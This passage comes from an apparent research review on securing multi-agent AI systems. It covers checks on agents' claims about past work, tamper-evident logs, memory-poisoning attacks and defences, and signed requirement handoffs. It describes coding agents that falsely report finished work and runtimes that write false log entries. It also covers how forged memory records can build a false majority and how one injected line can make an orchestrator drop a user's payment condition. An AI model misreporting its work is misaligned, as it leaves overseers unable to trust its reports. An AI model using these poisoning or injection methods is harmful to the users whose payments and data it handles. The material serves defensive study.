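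For comparison, Ghosh modelled how many of the same lies a receiver would accept using several other protocols, including Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which sets a standard format for messages between agents.

| Protocol | Main thing the receiver can check | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing about the claims | 712 |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | Who runs the sending agent | 712 |
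| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended receiver | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | The sender's signature on a web request | 682 |
| SCITT | Whether the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Whether a user authorised a purchase | 509 |
| AP2 | Whether a user authorised a purchase | 504 |
| PCM | Whether independent records support the claim | 10 |

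Together, AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 still let 365 lies through. SCITT could show that a record was genuine but not that it supported the claim. AP2 and Verifiable Intent caught most false claims of permission, but neither carries evidence about tests, servers or files, which were the subject of 450 of the lies tested. The table therefore mostly shows that these protocols serve a different purpose from checking claims about past actions.

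Ghosh designed PCM, chose the lies and modelled the other protocols from their specifications, without running their software. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ten used out-of-date evidence, seven exploited an unusual way of writing an internet address, and six cited approval for a smaller or different request. Ghosh then fixed the address and approval problems, added 47 messages and ran the test again. The final result shows that the fixes work on known lies, but someone else's lies might well reveal new gaps.

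### Claims in ordinary prose

PCM needs claims in a fixed format, but agents usually describe their work in ordinary sentences. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, tries to check such sentences. A small language model finds the ones that claim a completed action, and code compares them with signed receipts for tool calls. A receipt for a failed call, or for a different file, doesn't support the claim.

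The system judged 93.2% of 250 prepared cases correctly, and 76.67% of 60 replies from live tool use. Of the live replies, it caught 25 of the 26 with unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. In seven of those 13, the agent had honestly reported a failed attempt. The other six involved tools whose names the software didn't recognize, so a developer could probably fix some of the errors by adding the names.

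Maxwell prefers false alarms to missed claims, because a false alarm only makes the agent rewrite its reply. That preference is reasonable for a chat message, but if the same check held up payments, blocking 38% of honest reports would be hard to tolerate.

### When the evidence is out of date

All 10 lies that PCM accepted cited stale evidence, a record of a real event that a later event had undone. In five cases, a set of tests passed, someone changed the code, and the tests then failed, but the sender cited only the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version. Every claim was true as PCM defines it, because the tests had once passed and the agent had once written that content.

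Ghosh recommends that receivers refuse evidence above a certain age until PCM can detect this. They should measure the age from the oldest record, because a sender can always add newer ones. A receiver that has the file can also check that the file's hash matches the one in the claim, which rules out any later change.

Ghosh has designed two more remedies but not yet built them. In one, the sender must include every record from its session since the cited event, so it can't leave out the later failure. In the other, the executor tests a fresh copy of the code and records which version it tested, so the receiver can check that it is about to use the same version.

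PoEM has the same problem. If an agent validated a data source in January, the ledger entry would still let it skip validation in June, even if the source's data had changed. Rahman and Kim say such a system needs an expiry date or periodic revalidation. Their ledger entries have no timestamp, so the developer would have to add one.

Even fresh evidence can support less than the agent claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a database task in which two tests passed and the agent announced that everything was complete. When a table already had one kind of key, the new code stopped before restoring the missing indexes, and the tests didn't cover that case. PCM could prove that the test command succeeded, but not that the tests covered the relevant cases.

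### Why a log can't prove that nothing else happened

Some claims are about what an agent didn't do. A company might say that its agent never emailed a customer without approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that the agent's own log can never establish this.

Suppose the agent sends two approved emails and one unapproved email, and leaves the unapproved one out of its log. The log is identical to the one it would have written if it had sent only the approved emails. The company's claim is true in only one of these cases, and an auditor who has only the log can't tell which one happened, so the verdict should be "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they protect only the entries the agent wrote.

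An independent record can help decide between conflicting accounts of what an agent did. If every outgoing email passes through a mail gateway run by another team, the auditor can compare the gateway's list with the agent's log. In one of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the gateway lists four. The auditor then knows that the log omits an email, but not whether the agent sent it, because a person might have used the same account.

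A claim that an agent had approval for every email it sent is much easier to disprove than to support. A single email with no match in a complete list of approvals disproves it. To support it, the auditor needs a record that would have shown any unapproved email, and then has to match every email in that record with an approval.

PCM can't prove to B that an action never happened either, because A chooses which records to send. A can prove that it ran the tests but not that it made no other refund request. An auditor with the signer's whole log could look for other requests, but would find only those that went through the signer.

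### Who keeps the record

A ledger provides an independent check only on parties that can't write to it. In PoEM, the agent's own runtime writes the ledger. The ledger can still expose a forged memory, because the attacker in PoEM's test could write to memory but couldn't change the runtime. It is much less useful to an outside auditor, who has to trust the runtime to record its own actions accurately.

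Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what can happen when a runtime keeps its own records. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider write false entries. In 14 runs it left out something the model had said, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check because nobody had altered them after aider wrote them.

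Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent refused them and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. This or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

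One solution is to keep a second log, outside the agent's software, of everything that passes between that software and the model. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

PCM's signer is also separate from the agent, and the company can run it on a different machine. But PCM then depends on the signer, which uses one key to sign the messages, the grants and the state of the log. Anyone who stole that key could forge all three. PCM also depends on the executors to record tool names correctly, because it recognises a test run partly by the name of the tool. If an executor recorded a web request under the name of a command-line tool, a successful request could count as proof that the tests had passed.

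Finally, a tool can give a wrong answer. Maxwell notes that a faulty or malicious server can report success when nothing happened, and the system will still sign a receipt for that report. It will also sign one for a database lookup that returned the wrong account number.

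## When does asking for several independent sources help?

A signed receipt for a database lookup can't show that the database is right, but a second source might reveal an error. Several defences therefore collect multiple answers, copies or opinions and accept what most of them support. This works well when the sources err independently, but badly when a single cause can make most of them wrong at once.

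### Voting over random samples of memory

Sharma's signatures can't stop a legitimate user from storing a falsehood, so the second component of SMSR takes a vote. In its main configuration, it handles a question as follows:

1. It retrieves the 20 validly signed entries that best match the question.
2. It draws five of them at random, and the model answers using only those five.
3. It repeats this with fresh draws from the same 20 entries until it has five answers.
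4. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither.
5. The system returns an answer that has the most common label.

A poisoned entry gains nothing by ranking first among the 20, as the false exchanges in Karunanidhi's test did, because the draw ignores rank.

Sharma derives an upper bound on how often an attack can succeed. If *t* of the *m* candidates are poisoned and each draw takes *k* of them, the chance that a draw contains at least one poisoned entry is

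*p* = 1 − C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* entries from *m*. With 20 candidates, five drawn and one poisoned, *p* = 1 − 11,628/15,504 = 0.25. For a false answer to win a majority, at least three of the five draws must contain the poisoned entry. The draws are independent, so the chance of this is

bound = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

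The terms give the chances that exactly three, four or five draws contain the entry. For *p* = 0.25 they are 0.0879, 0.0146 and 0.0010, which add up to about 10.4%. The true rate should be lower, because the calculation assumes the model gives the attacker's answer whenever it sees the poisoned entry.

In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 10.9%). In the more realistic test, where the agent itself wrote and signed the false entry, the vote cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

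The proof has a small gap because it assumes that a malicious answer needs a strict majority to win, while the published algorithm returns the most common label. Five runs could produce a tie, with two malicious answers, two labelled "neither" and one correct. With seven runs, three malicious answers could win against two correct answers and two labelled "neither". A developer can close the gap by returning an answer only when one label has more than half the votes.

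### What happens with three poisoned entries

The bound rises quickly when the attacker stores more than one false entry.

| Poisoned entries among 20 | Chance that a draw contains one | Bound on attack success | Candidates needed for a bound of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% | 57 |

Sharma tested three poisoned entries only in a smaller store, which also held ten genuine ones. The attack succeeded 92.7% of the time, close to the 94.5% bound for a store of that size. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing roughly how many false entries an attacker could have stored. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates, but three differently worded notes about Halden's bank might pass both checks.

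Enlarging the pool also has a drawback, because random draws leave out genuine entries. If only one of the 20 candidates gives Halden's correct account number, it appears in a quarter of the draws, just as a single poisoned entry would. By the same calculation, at least three of the five draws would contain it only 10.4% of the time, so the agent would usually conclude that it doesn't know the number. The loss was much smaller in Sharma's tests, where accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85%. Elsewhere, it will depend on how often a company's memory repeats the facts the agent needs.

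### Why the vote must count meanings

Counting votes by matching identical answers favours the attacker. Suppose two runs output the same sentence giving a spending limit of $50,000, and three runs output that no limit was found, each in different words. A count of identical strings gives the false answer two votes and every other answer one. If the judge labels the answers by meaning instead, the three answers without a limit are grouped as "neither", which beats "malicious" by three votes to two.

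Sharma counted the same answers from a single run of 15 scenarios using both string matching and labels. The attack succeeded in 93.3% of scenarios by string matching and 13.3% by labels. The 13.3% was low by chance, since the rate over 450 trials in the same small store was 37.8%, but string matching clearly gives the higher rate.

An experiment can label answers "correct" and "malicious" because the researcher wrote both in advance. A deployed judge wouldn't have these labels, and if it did, it wouldn't need a vote. It would have to group the answers by what they assert, such as all those that give account 4417, and count the answers in each group.

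### Comparing the reasoning from each memory

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, also use memories to check each other, but consider each retrieved memory separately. They argue that a poisoned record may look harmless until the agent applies it to a particular request. Their example is a note to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which sounds sensible but helps an attacker who sends a fraudulent email that looks urgent.

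Suppose the payment agent retrieves four notes about Halden. A-MemGuard then does the following:

1. The model combines the payment request with one note at a time and explains what the note implies.
2. It reduces each explanation to a short chain, such as "invoice → pay into → account 2086".
3. A judge model compares the chains and marks any that don't fit with the others.
4. The agent discards the notes behind the marked chains and plans the payment from the rest.
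5. The system saves the marked chains as "lessons". If a later plan resembles one, the agent has to reconsider it.

If three notes lead to account 2086 and one leads to 4417, the agent discards the note about 4417. It would do the same if Halden really had changed banks and only one note mentioned the change.

Wei and colleagues tested this against AgentPoison on a medical-records agent, using two models and two retrieval methods. Their headline reduction of over 95% matches the results at the retrieval stage, where the attack success rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. But 6% to 36% of attacks still succeeded from start to finish, depending on the model and retrieval method. On a question-answering agent, this share fell from between 28% and 54% to between 18% and 43%. The success rate of MINJA, a query-only attack, fell from about two-thirds to a quarter.

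Retrieving more memories made A-MemGuard's defence stronger. In one configuration, 42% of attacks succeeded when the agent retrieved two memories and 4% when it retrieved eight. Sunil and colleagues found the opposite in agents that didn't compare their memories, because each extra record was another chance for a poisoned one to reach the prompt. In A-MemGuard, each extra record also adds a vote, and most votes come from genuine records.

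Besides comparing the chains, the judge is instructed to check whether each one is safe, so some of the benefit may come from an ordinary content check rather than from the comparison. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a measure of how far each chain's embedding lay from the average, at least 72% of attacks succeeded at every threshold they tested.

### Why tests of A-MemGuard disagree

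Two other groups of tests reached very different conclusions about A-MemGuard. They used different attacks, and they also implemented the defence differently.

| Test | What the check compared | False entries | Success without the check | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, medical agent | Reasoning from each retrieved memory | A small share of the memory | 100% | 6–36% |
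| Sharma, company policies | One answer with memory and one without | 1, alongside 20 genuine entries | 93% (in a smaller store) | 3.8% |
| Karamchandani and colleagues, medical agent | New entries and groups of earlier ones | 13 that supported each other | 100% | 100% |

Sharma's version has the model answer once using the retrieved memories and once without them, and uses the second answer if the two differ. It never compares memories with each other. The policies in the test belonged to an invented company, so the model had no information about them, and the check almost always rejected the attacker's claim. But a true policy would have been just as unfamiliar, so the check could easily reject correct memories too. The 3.8% is therefore evidence that ignoring memory protects against false memories, whereas A-MemGuard is meant to protect an agent that still uses its memory.

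Karamchandani and colleagues designed FARMA, the forged-log attack described earlier, to defeat a majority check. Its 13 forged records support each other, so a genuine record that disagreed with them would look like the outlier. On the medical agent, a model judge did no better than simple rules. On the other two agents, simple rules lowered the attack success rate by only 6 and 10 percentage points. With 50 trials each, those differences could be due to chance.

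This test broke Wei and colleagues' stated assumption that most of the memory is genuine. The comparison runs, which had no attack, started from an empty memory, so the attacked agents may have had few or no genuine records to compare with the forgeries. The result shows that an attacker who can keep writing to memory can create a false majority, but it doesn't contradict the original tests.

A-MemGuard also needs several memories to compare. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, includes an adapted version of the defence that skips the comparison when there is only one record, because there are no others to form a consensus. If the payment agent retrieved only the Halden note, that version would let it through unchecked.

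### Sending one message over several routes

The same approach can protect messages sent between agents. Agents in different companies often communicate through gateways that decrypt the traffic, so a hijacked gateway can change an account number before passing the message on. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) sends copies of each message through several gateways or services and checks that most of them agree.

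The sending agent writes its message once, so the copies don't depend on a model giving the same answer twice. Code turns the message into a fixed string of bytes and calculates its hash. The sender then uses 2*t* + 1 routes, where *t* is the number of bad routes it can tolerate. Of these, *t* + 1 carry the message and its hash, and the other *t* carry only the hash. The receiver accepts a message only if more than half of all the routes deliver its hash.

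For *t* = 2, there are five routes. Three carry the full message and two carry the hash, and the receiver needs three matching hashes. Suppose the orchestrator sends an instruction to pay account 2086:

- If attackers control two routes and change the number to 4417, two hashes support the false message and three support the original. At least one honest route carries the full text, so the receiver can recover it.
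- If the two bad routes send nothing, the other three still agree and the message gets through.
- If a third route fails by accident, only two honest hashes arrive. The receiver rejects the message, because it counts votes out of five even when some are missing.
- If attackers control three routes, the receiver accepts account 4417.
- If the orchestrator itself sends account 4417, all five hashes match and the receiver accepts it.

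MIRROR can therefore expose altered routes but not a lying or mistaken sender.

Lun and colleagues tested five routes with several agent frameworks. The attack never succeeded when it controlled one or two routes and always succeeded when it controlled three or more. They point out that this follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the code counts correctly. A model-based checker also stopped nearly all the attacks but blocked up to 44% of legitimate outputs.

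The routes in these tests were parallel requests to a single backend, so the results don show whether real routes fail independently. If one provider runs all five routes, an intruder at that provider controls every vote. Lun and colleagues recommend spreading the routes so that no provider, region or administrator has a majority. If three providers run two, two and one routes, the system can survive the loss of any one provider, but any two providers together still have a majority of the votes.

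The MIRROR paper also acknowledges that digital signatures are better where the agents have keys, because the receiver can then detect a change on a single route without needing a majority. MIRROR is for systems where managing keys would be too difficult, though finding independent routes then becomes the problem.

### Checking subtasks before others build on them

Agents that divide a request often depend on each other's results. One agent might find Halden's invoice, another look up the account and a third make the payment. If the second agent gets the account wrong, the third can do its work correctly and still pay the wrong account.

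*Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes SeqCV to catch such errors early. SeqCV runs the subtasks one after another, and each agent works from all the answers verified so far. After an agent writes a short stretch of text, SeqCV checks whether several different models consistently support it. If they don't, SeqCV discards the text and splits the subtask into smaller ones.

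SeqCV was up to 30% more accurate than existing agent systems on several reasoning and coordination tasks. It also completed more useful work than systems that run subtasks in parallel, because it didn't have to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly.

SeqCV accepts statements that express knowledge the models share, so it is suitable for catching arithmetic slips or misread instructions. But none of the models would know Halden's account number from training. They would all rely on the stored note, and four models reading the same false note could easily agree. Once SeqCV had accepted the number, the models would treat it as settled in later subtasks.

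### When several voters amount to one

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose a way to measure this problem. They list the things that could go wrong, such as an outdated database or a faulty tool, and trace which voters each one could mislead. They then calculate

cut = the smallest number of faults that could together reach enough voters to approve an action

Suppose an action needs three approvals from five reviewers. If three reviewers rely on the same database, corrupting that database could produce all the approvals needed. Adding more reviewers under the same rule wouldn't prevent this, since the original three could still approve the action alone. The developer would have to give some of those three a different source or require more approvals.

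Shared sources can be hard to spot. Two reviewers might use separate services that both read from one database, so the cut looks like 2 but is really 1. He and Yu recommend treating unknown connections as shared. This will sometimes underestimate the protection, but wrongly assuming that sources are independent could mean a single fault is enough to get a payment approved.

For example, an agent might propose deleting a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, while the network traffic and the database's own status both show active users. Three models reading the monitoring report could all approve the deletion. If each model read a different one of these sources instead, two would have evidence against the deletion.

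In a simulation where two of three reviewers had to approve, three different models reading the same faulty evidence approved an unsafe action 96.8% of the time. Three copies of one model with separate evidence did so 6.7% of the time. This doesn't rule out a benefit from using different models, because the reviewers were simulated with random numbers and the comparison left out faults that affect every copy of a model. Leaving out those faults made the test easier for the copies than it would be in practice.

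### Shared mistakes between models

Different models can also make the same mistake without sharing a source. Suppose each of three checkers wrongly approves 10% of bad payments, and a payment needs two approvals. If their mistakes are independent, 2.8% of bad payments get through. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% get through, the same as with a single checker.

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member, and giving more weight to accurate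 models helped only a little.

Choosing better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models that shared a developer or architecture.

A mixed panel can still be useful for approving actions. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) tested a panel of reviewers with different models and roles on proposed changes to computer systems. The panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single checker. But some reviewers could veto a change, so the improvement doesn't come from majority voting alone.

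A veto acts on disagreement that a majority vote ignores. On 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, even though the majority was often wrong. A payment system could therefore stop and check with a person whenever any source disagrees. This would catch more errors than a majority vote, but it would also block more legitimate payments.

### Shared credentials

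Voters that use different models and sources can still depend on one password. If the same administrator account can edit both the supplier registry and the finance team's call log, an intruder who takes over that account can forge a confirmation in each. TMA-NM's rule that two trusted parties must confirm a value would then give no more protection than requiring one confirmation. A rule that several signers must approve a payment has the same weakness if one machine holds all their keys.

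Two useful checks on Halden's new account would be the bank's record of who owns it and a call to a phone number the company had on file before the change. The attacker's web page can't alter either one, but it could supply the phone number if the employee looked it up there instead.

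## How can a receiving agent check that a handoff kept the user's requirements?

In the earlier example, the employee wanted Halden's invoice paid only into an account that the finance team had confirmed by phone, but the orchestrator dropped that condition. Without it, the payment agent will not wait for the call. The agent's software could run five kinds of check on the shortened message, but only the last would detect the missing condition.

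| What the check covers | Example | Result for "pay Halden's invoice" |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Did the company's orchestrator send the message? | Pass |
| Format | Does it name a supplier, an invoice and an amount? | Pass |
| Allowed values | Is the amount positive, in a currency the company uses? | Pass |
| Protocol state | Is the invoice still unpaid, and is payment the next step? | Pass |
| Original request | Does it include every condition the employee set? | Fail |

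### What A2A and MCP authenticate

In A2A, the message standard described earlier, each agent publishes an Agent Card with its address, abilities and login requirements. The operator can sign the card, but signing it and checking the signature are both optional. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that someone who altered an unsigned card could redirect requests to another host or remove a login requirement. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that even a valid signature doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

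These signatures don't cover what the agents send each other. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Signed but Not Safe* that A2A defines no integrity fields for messages or task results. Encrypting the connection doesn't stop a hijacked gateway from rewriting them. Developers can add their own signatures, as PCM does. The draft specification *Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026) proposes a signed envelope, with a stated purpose and expiry date, that A2A could carry.

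The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. When a web-based server uses it, the client sends an access token with every request, and the server must check that the token was meant for that server. Anyone who steals the token can send requests that look legitimate, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification. The server also can't use the token to check the content of a request. The formats for tool calls and results in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) have no field for a signature.

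### Checking format, values and state

MCP does more to standardise format. A tool can publish a schema listing the fields it expects or returns and their types. The server must validate inputs and return results that match the schema, while the client is only advised to validate those results. A schema can catch a missing account number, but it can't catch a mix-up between 4417 and 2086, because both are valid numbers.

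To check protocol state, software needs information about earlier steps in the task. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to link one call to the next. Instead, the server has to issue an identifier, such as a basket number, and the agent has to send it back with each call. The server should also check that the caller has permission to use that basket, because having its number doesn't prove that.

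Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, combine these checks in a proxy, a program that inspects messages on their way between two agents. They designed it for A2A and tested it on agents dividing two goods. Its rules include the following:

- An offer must contain a task number, a turn number, the proposed shares and a deadline.
- The shares of each good can't add up to more than 1.
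- The turn number must be one higher than in the previous message.
- Nobody can change the deadline once the task has started.

If a message breaks a firm rule, the proxy returns it to the sender with an error. If a message breaks no firm rule but looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for the sender than its last one, the proxy forwards it with a note. A developer can adapt the proxy to another protocol by writing a new set of rules.

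Rules like these also need testing on legitimate messages. The rule about shares counts both agents' latest proposals, so read literally, it would stop two bargainers from each asking for 60% of the same good, which is a normal way to start bargaining.

In tests on two Llama models, with 30 negotiations per condition, agents that used structured messages always reached a deal, with or without the proxy. The proxy made the outcomes more consistent, but hardly better on average. The smaller model's deals achieved 78.2% of the best possible joint value with the proxy and 75.8% without it. The larger model's deals achieved 82.8% with the proxy and 83.5% without it. Albayaydh and Zhao didn't test tampering.

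They also ran auctions with the proxy active. One agent's instructions gave the item a value of 90, and under the auction's rules the best bid was exactly 90. The larger model always bid that amount, but the smaller one did so in only one of 30 auctions, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. A bid of 75 is well formed, within the allowed range and on time, so it passes the proxy's checks. To detect the mistake, the proxy would need the agent's original instructions in a form that code can check.

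### From a sentence to a rule

In Chen and colleagues' method, the orchestrator writes each of the user's requirements as a verbatim quote and a predicate, which is a small logical rule that ordinary code can evaluate. They call the list a requirement manifest.

One of their test requests is about access to a company's computer systems. The agents must set `admin_grant`, `security_review` and `vendor_vpn` to either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The request contains the sentence "If 'security_review' is 1, then 'vendor_vpn' must be 0." With a signed manifest, the system handles this requirement in seven steps:

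1. The orchestrator copies the sentence and writes the predicate: `security_review` = 1 ⇒ `vendor_vpn` = 0.
2. Code checks that the quote appears word for word in the request and that the predicate uses only known settings and operations. If not, it drops the item.
3. Code adds the task's identifier and a single-use number, converts the manifest to canonical form and signs it with a key that no model can see.
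4. When the manifest arrives, code checks the signature before any other agent starts work.
5. Two worker agents propose values for their own settings, and a third agent, the merger, combines them. Suppose it sets all three to 1.
6. Code evaluates the predicate. Since `security_review` is 1 and `vendor_vpn` isn't 0, it returns the decision to the merger with the quoted sentence.
7. The merger has one chance to correct the decision. If it changes `vendor_vpn` to 0, the system carries out the decision. If the decision still breaks a rule, the system abstains, meaning that it takes no action.

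If a relay changes the sentence to say that `vendor_vpn` "should ideally be 0" and replaces the predicate with one that is always true, the signature check in step 4 fails and the system stops. If the manifest were unsigned, the code would check the decision against the altered predicate and approve it.

The reported runs used an HMAC for the signature. A later replay of 832 stored manifests with Ed25519 signatures did not change any of the verdicts.

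### Testing six kinds of handoff

Agents often lose requirements without any attack. Chen and colleagues cite a finance benchmark in which the loss or weakening of policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% with an orchestrator and subagents. To separate this kind of loss from tampering, they wrote 48 fictional business requests, each with two mandatory requirements, some preferences and a withdrawn rule as a distraction. They chose preferences that would push an agent toward breaking the key requirement if the agent had lost it. They showed the full request only to the orchestrator.

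They compared six ways of passing on the requirements:

- a free-text summary
- a structured list in JSON, a common data format
- the same structured list, with a model-based checker that could send the decision back or stop it
- an unsigned manifest, with code checking the decision
- a signed manifest, with the same code
- a signed manifest built from the correct requirements, to show what would happen if the orchestrator made no mistakes

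They tested each one under five conditions, which they call threats, although the first two involve no attacker. In the first, nothing interfered. In the second, a relay condensed the handoff to 120 words or fewer. In the third, a relay weakened or removed the key requirement. In the fourth, one worker read in a false tool result that the user had revised the requirement. In the fifth, the merger read in a false tool result that the requirement was only advisory.

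The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before running the models. They later made several changes, some after seeing results, but fixed each one before the runs or analysis it affected. The first pilot failed because Qwen3-8B, the small model in the main test, wrapped its answers in extra formatting that the software couldn't read, so they changed the software to accept it.

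### Results on Qwen3-8B

The main measure was unsafe commits, which are decisions the system carries out even though they break at least one of the user's requirements. Each figure in the table is based on 48 runs.

| Handoff | No interference | Condensed | Tampering | False note to worker | False note to merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Structured | 56.2% | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
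| Structured, model-based checker | 18.8% | 16.7% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned manifest | 14.6% | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Correct manifest, signed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the three attacks, unsafe commits fell from 69.4% with structured handoffs to 9.0% with signed manifests, a difference of 60.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 51.4 to 69.4).

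Much of this improvement comes from checking decisions in code, not from signing. When nothing interfered, signed and unsigned manifests did equally well, and both did far better than structured handoffs. Signing made a clear difference only under tampering, where it cut unsafe commits from 79.2% to 0%, a result that follows directly from how signatures work.

The agents didn't make better decisions, either. With unsigned manifests and no interference, 64.6% of the merger's first decisions broke a requirement. The code caught most of them, and the system often had to give up. Without interference, signed manifests and structured handoffs each led to a correct, completed decision in 43.8% of runs. But the system with signed manifests abstained in another 39.6% of runs, while the one with structured handoffs never abstained.

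Across all five conditions, correct completions differed by only 0.4 points, but the confidence interval was wide, from 14.2 points worse for signed manifests to 13.3 points better. Under tampering, the system with signed manifests abstained in 97.9% of runs and completed none, so an attacker who controls the relay can still stop all the work.

A signed manifest also can't be shortened, because any change invalidates the signature. In the test, only 2.1% of condensed manifests failed the check, but the relay had been told to keep the format. A more aggressive summariser would probably cause more failures.

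### Code against a model-based checker

In the runs with signed manifests, Chen and colleagues also gave a model-based checker the same manifest and decision as the code, but ignored its verdict. In 61 of these runs, a tool result was false and the merger's first decision broke a requirement. The code flagged 78.7% of these decisions and the model flagged 59.0%. On 28 sound decisions from runs without an attacker, the code's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points lower than the model's.

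The code evaluates predicates exactly, so when it missed a bad decision, the manifest must have been wrong or incomplete. The model worked from the same flawed manifests and added its own mistakes. A stronger model or a better prompt might narrow the gap between the model and the code, but the researchers tested neither.

The checker that could stop decisions was also weak against tampering, because it compared the decision with the altered handoff. Under tampering, 52.1% of its runs ended in an unsafe commit. Averaged over all conditions, it used 1.51 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a plain structured handoff. Signed manifests used 1.25 times as many, including the tokens used by the checker whose verdict nobody used.

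### When the model already keeps the requirements

The other models kept requirements in a structured list much better than Qwen3-8B did, so the manifest had less to improve. The table compares structured handoffs with signed manifests. The two larger tests used 36 requests, and the test of GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, used 12.

| Model | Handoff | Correct completions, no interference | Unsafe commits, no interference | Unsafe commits, tampering |
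|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Structured | 97.2% | 2.8% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Signed manifest | 63.9% | 11.1% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b | Structured | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100% |
| gemma-4-12b | Signed manifest | 77.8% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Structured | 100% | 0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Signed manifest | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |

On all three models, signed manifests prevented every unsafe commit under tampering but did slightly worse than structured handoffs when nothing interfered. The orchestrator sometimes wrote a wrong predicate, which the code then enforced. Without interference, unsafe commits differed by only one to three runs per model, and the researchers didn't test these differences for significance.

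The loss of completed work is larger on gpt-oss-20b, partly because of a formatting problem. In 8 of 36 tasks, the orchestrator produced no usable manifest. The code dropped every item in five of them and couldn't read the output in the other three. A developer could probably fix the unreadable outputs, but the wrong predicates would remain.

If a developer's model already follows structured requirements reliably, the main reason to sign a manifest is that someone might tamper with it in transit. That might apply to larger models too, but Chen and colleagues didn't test any flagship model.

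### A requirement corrupted before signing

When the signed manifest was built from the correct requirements, Qwen3-8B made no unsafe commits, so the remaining failures came from extraction, the step in which the orchestrator reads the request and writes the manifest. Qwen3-8B captured the key requirement correctly in 80.9% of its manifests. More often, it mistakenly treated preferences as mandatory, as it did in 54 of the 139 items that passed the code's checks. The quotes in those items were genuine, so checking them against the request didn't catch the mistake.

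An attacker can also cause such errors. In another preregistered test, the researchers added one hostile line to the text that the orchestrator read. The line withdrew the key requirement, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out.

| Model | Structured: normal → with hostile line | Signed manifest: normal → with hostile line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% → 79.2% | 14.6% → 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% → 72.2% | 11.1% → 63.9% |
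| gemma-4-12b | 8.3% → 97.2% | 16.7% → 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0% → 75.0% | 8.3% → 75.0% |

The percentages are rates of unsafe commits. With the hostile line present, every unsafe commit in the signed-manifest runs came from a manifest that was already wrong when the code signed it. The signature then protected the attacker's version from changes on its way to the merger. The quote check couldn't stop this because the hostile line had become part of the text that the code searched for quotes.

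In the Halden case, the employee might paste a supplier's email into the request, with a line at the bottom saying that phone confirmation is no longer necessary. The orchestrator could then leave the phone confirmation condition out of the manifest, and every later check would pass.

A simpler approach is to send the user's original words to each agent. Chen and colleagues cite the MasDrift benchmark, in which repeating the original request at every call reduced unauthorised actions, but they didn't test this themselves. Sending the original words would avoid losing conditions in a summary, but every agent would also read any email pasted into the request.

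### Checking the manifest before signing it

The researchers propose eight checks on the extraction step and built a program, or gate, that applies six of them before signing:

- Every item must quote the request, and its predicate must use the settings and numbers in the quote.
- The quote must come from the user's own text, not from forwarded material.
- A mandatory item must contain a word such as "must", "only" or "never".
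- Every sentence in the request that contains such a word must have a valid item in the manifest, unless the sentence is marked as withdrawn or advisory.
- An item with a condition or exception must cover all the settings named in the sentence.
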